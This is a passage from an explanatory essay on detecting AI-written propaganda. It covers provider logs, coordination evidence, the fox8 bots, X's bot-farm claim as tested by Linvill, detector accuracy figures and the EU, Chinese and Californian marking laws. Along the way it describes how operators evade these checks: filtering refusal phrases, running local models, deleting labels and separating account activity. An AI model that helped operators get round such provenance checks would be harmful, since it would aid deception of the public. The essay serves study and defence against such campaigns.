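Keeping everything for longer would help investigators, but it would also preserve the private conversations of a great many innocent people. A provider could reduce this risk by instead storing *fingerprints*, short numbers computed from each run of several words. Staff couldn't read a conversation from its fingerprints, but they could check whether a known text was among the answers. The check could still work if someone had changed a few words, because some of the runs would be intact.

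If a whistleblower uses a model to tidy up an anonymous complaint and then publishes it, anyone with access to the fingerprints could look up the whistleblower's account, just as they could with a customer code, though the provider can at least delete the fingerprints.

A company's records also cover only its own models. The Chinese operator in OpenAI's February report described hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and said the wider effort used AI models running on local machines. OpenAI could see that effort only through the reports the operator brought to ChatGPT.

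Companies can fill some of the gaps by sharing what they find. In October 2025, OpenAI linked an operation Anthropic had exposed to one OpenAI had disrupted the year before, and credited Anthropic's published report for the connection. The investigation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) began with a lead from WhatsApp. Outside researchers can also supply leads, and leaked refusals are among the easiest for them to find.

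Finally, identifying a customer account doesn't necessarily identify the person behind it. Dark Clark's operators used VPNs, and OpenAI couldn't establish which organisation employed them, though it found hints of a connection with Politology, a Russian influence network. Lautman reports that outside investigators had separately found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions connected with Politology's work in the Central African Republic, but they didn't establish that those subscriptions were connected to Dark Clark. If a provider could match such an invoice to an account, it might learn more about who was responsible than it could from the text.

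### Accounts that act together

Most of the evidence against fox8 came from signs of coordination, such as shared links and dense mutual following. These signs don't depend on who or what wrote the posts, so they can expose accounts that a provider can't recognise from its records.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of X accounts. OpenAI had banned ChatGPT users who were writing posts against American tariffs for the first group, whose accounts were fake. The second group falsely claimed that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data, but none of its accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models. Neither a trace built into ChatGPT nor a search of OpenAI's records would have found the second group.

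OpenAI connected the two groups through their behaviour. Accounts making the false claims repeatedly reposted and replied to the tariff accounts. Accounts from both groups also once quoted the same tweet by an unrelated user within a few hours of each other. OpenAI checked every account that had quoted the tweet, and all of them appeared to be fake, dated from late 2025, and had few or no followers. The shared quote would have been weak evidence if the tweet had been popular, since thousands of strangers might have quoted it on the same day.

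Evidence of coordination doesn't show that a model wrote anything, and coordination isn't always misuse. Campaign volunteers and football fans also post the same links at the same time. A careful operator can make coordination harder to detect. OpenAI's June report describes a second group that wrote about American data centres and planned to keep backup accounts and separate its accounts' activity so that Facebook wouldn't notice the connection. A lone persona such as Hoskins gives investigators even less evidence of coordination.

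### X's 200,000 accounts

Social media companies have the best data on coordination, but outsiders often cannot verify their findings. In 2026, X announced that it had found a Chinese bot farm of roughly 200,000 accounts, 200 of which were posting about American data centres in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate". In the announcement, X named none of the accounts and gave no figures for their reach.

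TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* describes how Linvill tested X's claim. One of the screenshots X published contained an obscure hashtag, *capacityauction*, about an auction in which a power grid operator buys future generating capacity. Linvill searched for the hashtag on a Clemson platform that keeps data from accounts X has suspended, and found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. X had probably suspended the accounts before they attracted followers. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," Linvill said, whereas X's announcement had 3.2 million views.

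Linvill's search shows that the part of the campaign Linvill could find had no audience, which was the most important fact missing from the announcement. The search can't show that X was wrong about the size of the bot farm. Fifty-nine accounts is about 30% of the 200, and the others may have used different hashtags. The search also provides no information about the remaining 199,800.

OpenAI had described the same campaign in June, reporting that it had banned the ChatGPT accounts involved and found no evidence that the campaign had spread beyond its own activity. Linvill called the two sets of posts "very, very clearly connected", and some of the posts in X's screenshots had already appeared in OpenAI's report. An ordinary hashtag led Linvill to the posts, much as the phrase "as an AI language model" had led to fox8. The hashtag had the advantage that the operators had no reason to filter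 it out, since they had chosen it themselves.

### Detectors that read the text

A detector that relies on general features of the writing can work on text from any model, including an open-weight model on a private machine. It doesn't require a provider's help, but it can misclassify text, especially short posts.

Trokhymovych and colleagues measure detectors by *AUC* (area under the curve), the chance that a detector ranks a random machine-written text above a random human one. Their best detector scored about 0.97 on single posts from their own data, but no detector scored above about 0.72 on single fox8 posts.

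Averaging scores across all of an account's posts mattered much more than the choice of detector. On fox8 accounts, the team's three main detectors reached 0.941, 0.972 and 0.989. With only 20 posts per account, the best of them still reached about 0.97. Someone choosing a detector in advance couldn't have known which of the three would do best, so 0.989 is slightly optimistic.

An AUC doesn't show how many honest people a detector would flag, because that depends on where the investigator sets the threshold. For a rough idea, suppose that the scores of human and machine-written texts each follow a bell curve of the same width. If the investigator accepts a false positive rate of 1%, the share of machine-written texts caught is

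$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})-2.33\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Real scores may not follow this pattern, but the formula shows how much difference a seemingly small change in AUC can make:

| Test | AUC | Share caught at 1% false positives (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Single posts, the team's own data | 0.97 | 63% |
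| Single fox8 posts | 0.72 | 7% |
| Fox8 accounts, 20 posts each | 0.97 | 63% |
| Fox8 accounts, all available posts | 0.989 | 82% |

Even the result in the last row isn't good enough for searching a whole platform. If 1,000 of a million accounts were bots, the detector would catch about 820 of them and wrongly flag about 9,990 people, so only about 8% of flagged accounts would be bots. Like a watermark, it would be far more useful for checking a few hundred accounts that already share links or followers.

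Performance also depends on the text. The team's best detector scored 0.920 on posts under 50 characters and 0.990 on those over 150. It did worse when the generating model was larger or had seen examples of the imitated user's conversations, and an operator can arrange both. The detector scored only 0.733 in Chinese, but above 0.93 in each of the other 16 languages.

Fox8 is also an easy test by current standards. The posts date from 2023, and the accounts were included because their own posts revealed them as bots. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that detectors that do well on fox8 may struggle with newer bots. They also say that nobody should use their own detector to ban accounts automatically, because it can mistake real people for bots.

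### Marks required by law

The marking duty in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began in August 2026, covers synthetic images, audio and video as well as text. The marking method has to be as effective, robust and reliable as is technically feasible, taking into account its cost and the limits of each kind of content. An amendment that took effect in July gave providers until 2 December to comply for systems on the market before August.

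The article doesn't exempt short text. A provider that can't reliably mark a two-sentence reply would have to argue that doing so isn't technically feasible, which is reasonable given how little evidence a watermark can put in 25 tokens. The second draft of the accompanying code of practice, from March 2026, combined a watermark with signed metadata, which is information about a file's origin carried with the file. Metadata does little to catch bots, because it is lost when someone copies the words into a post.

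A separate part of Article 50 applies to people and organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest. They must disclose that AI generated the text, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A network like CopyCop would ignore this rule, but breaking it might give authorities another reason to act.

The Act exempts much open-source AI from its other duties, but not from Article 50. However, the marking duty falls on the provider of an AI *system*, such as a chat service, and a set of downloadable weights is only a model. A company that builds a public service on Llama therefore has to mark the service's output. In practice, the law can't make someone who runs a private copy do the same.

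China's rules, in force since 1 September 2025, come closer to requiring a planted phrase. Covered services must put a visible notice at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in the middle of generated text, or in the interface around it. Under a mandatory standard, the notice must include a term for AI and a word such as "generated". Providers must also add metadata that identifies the service and gives the content a reference number. Social media platforms must check for this metadata and label posts accordingly.

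The Chinese rules also combine marks with records. A provider may supply text without the visible notice if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the provider must keep the relevant logs for at least six months. The rules forbid maliciously removing or forging labels. But a notice in the interface isn't copied with the text, and a user can delete a notice in the text as easily as any other phrase. The rules also do nothing about the Chinese operators in OpenAI's reports when they use ChatGPT, which OpenAI doesn't offer in China.

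California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to mark images, video and audio, but not text. An older Californian law, which does cover text, bans using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote, unless the bot discloses that it's a bot. Because the law relies on the operator to make that disclosure, it adds no trace to the posts of anyone who breaks it.

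None of these laws requires a mark on refusals in particular. The European mark doesn't have to identify the customer, and the Chinese reference number would do so only if the provider recorded who requested the content.

### Who can check without asking permission?

These methods differ a great deal in whose cooperation an investigator needs:

| Method | What it can show | What it misses | Who can use it |
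|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's records | Which customer requested a text, and often why | Deleted records and other companies' models | The provider |
| Coordination | Which accounts belong together | Lone accounts and careful operators | The platform, and outsiders who have its data |
| Content detector | That a model probably wrote the posts | Many short posts | Anyone with enough posts, if the detector is public |
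| Watermarks in current use | That a marked model wrote or processed the text | Unmarked models, heavy rewording and most single posts | The provider and those it approves |
| Public phrase in refusals | That a model probably wrote the post | Operators who filter, and every answer that isn't a refusal | Anyone who can search the posts |

Provider records are the strongest of these for identifying customers and judging misuse, because they can contain the operator's instructions as well as the text. They are also the hardest to check. OpenAI's June and August reports state which posts its models wrote, but neither explains how OpenAI made the comparison, and outsiders can't repeat it.

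This matters more when the company has an interest in the result. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, said that every report of Chinese propaganda about data centres he had seen came from a big technology company with a "vested interest" in building them. The reports could still be true, and Linvill's search supported part of OpenAI's, but the companies' interest is a good reason to want evidence that others can examine.

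A public phrase would add evidence of this kind. Researchers could find posts containing it and publish them without asking the provider for records or access to a detector. Trokhymovych and colleagues have released a detector that anyone can use, but a phrase people almost never write is much stronger evidence about a single post, unless someone is quoting or faking it. The phrase would also let researchers find operations that a provider has overlooked or would rather not publicise.

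Researchers searching for a planted phrase would still depend on social media companies. Linvill could check X's claim because Clemson had kept data from accounts that X had suspended. Without a similar archive, researchers would need a platform that still lets outsiders search its posts.
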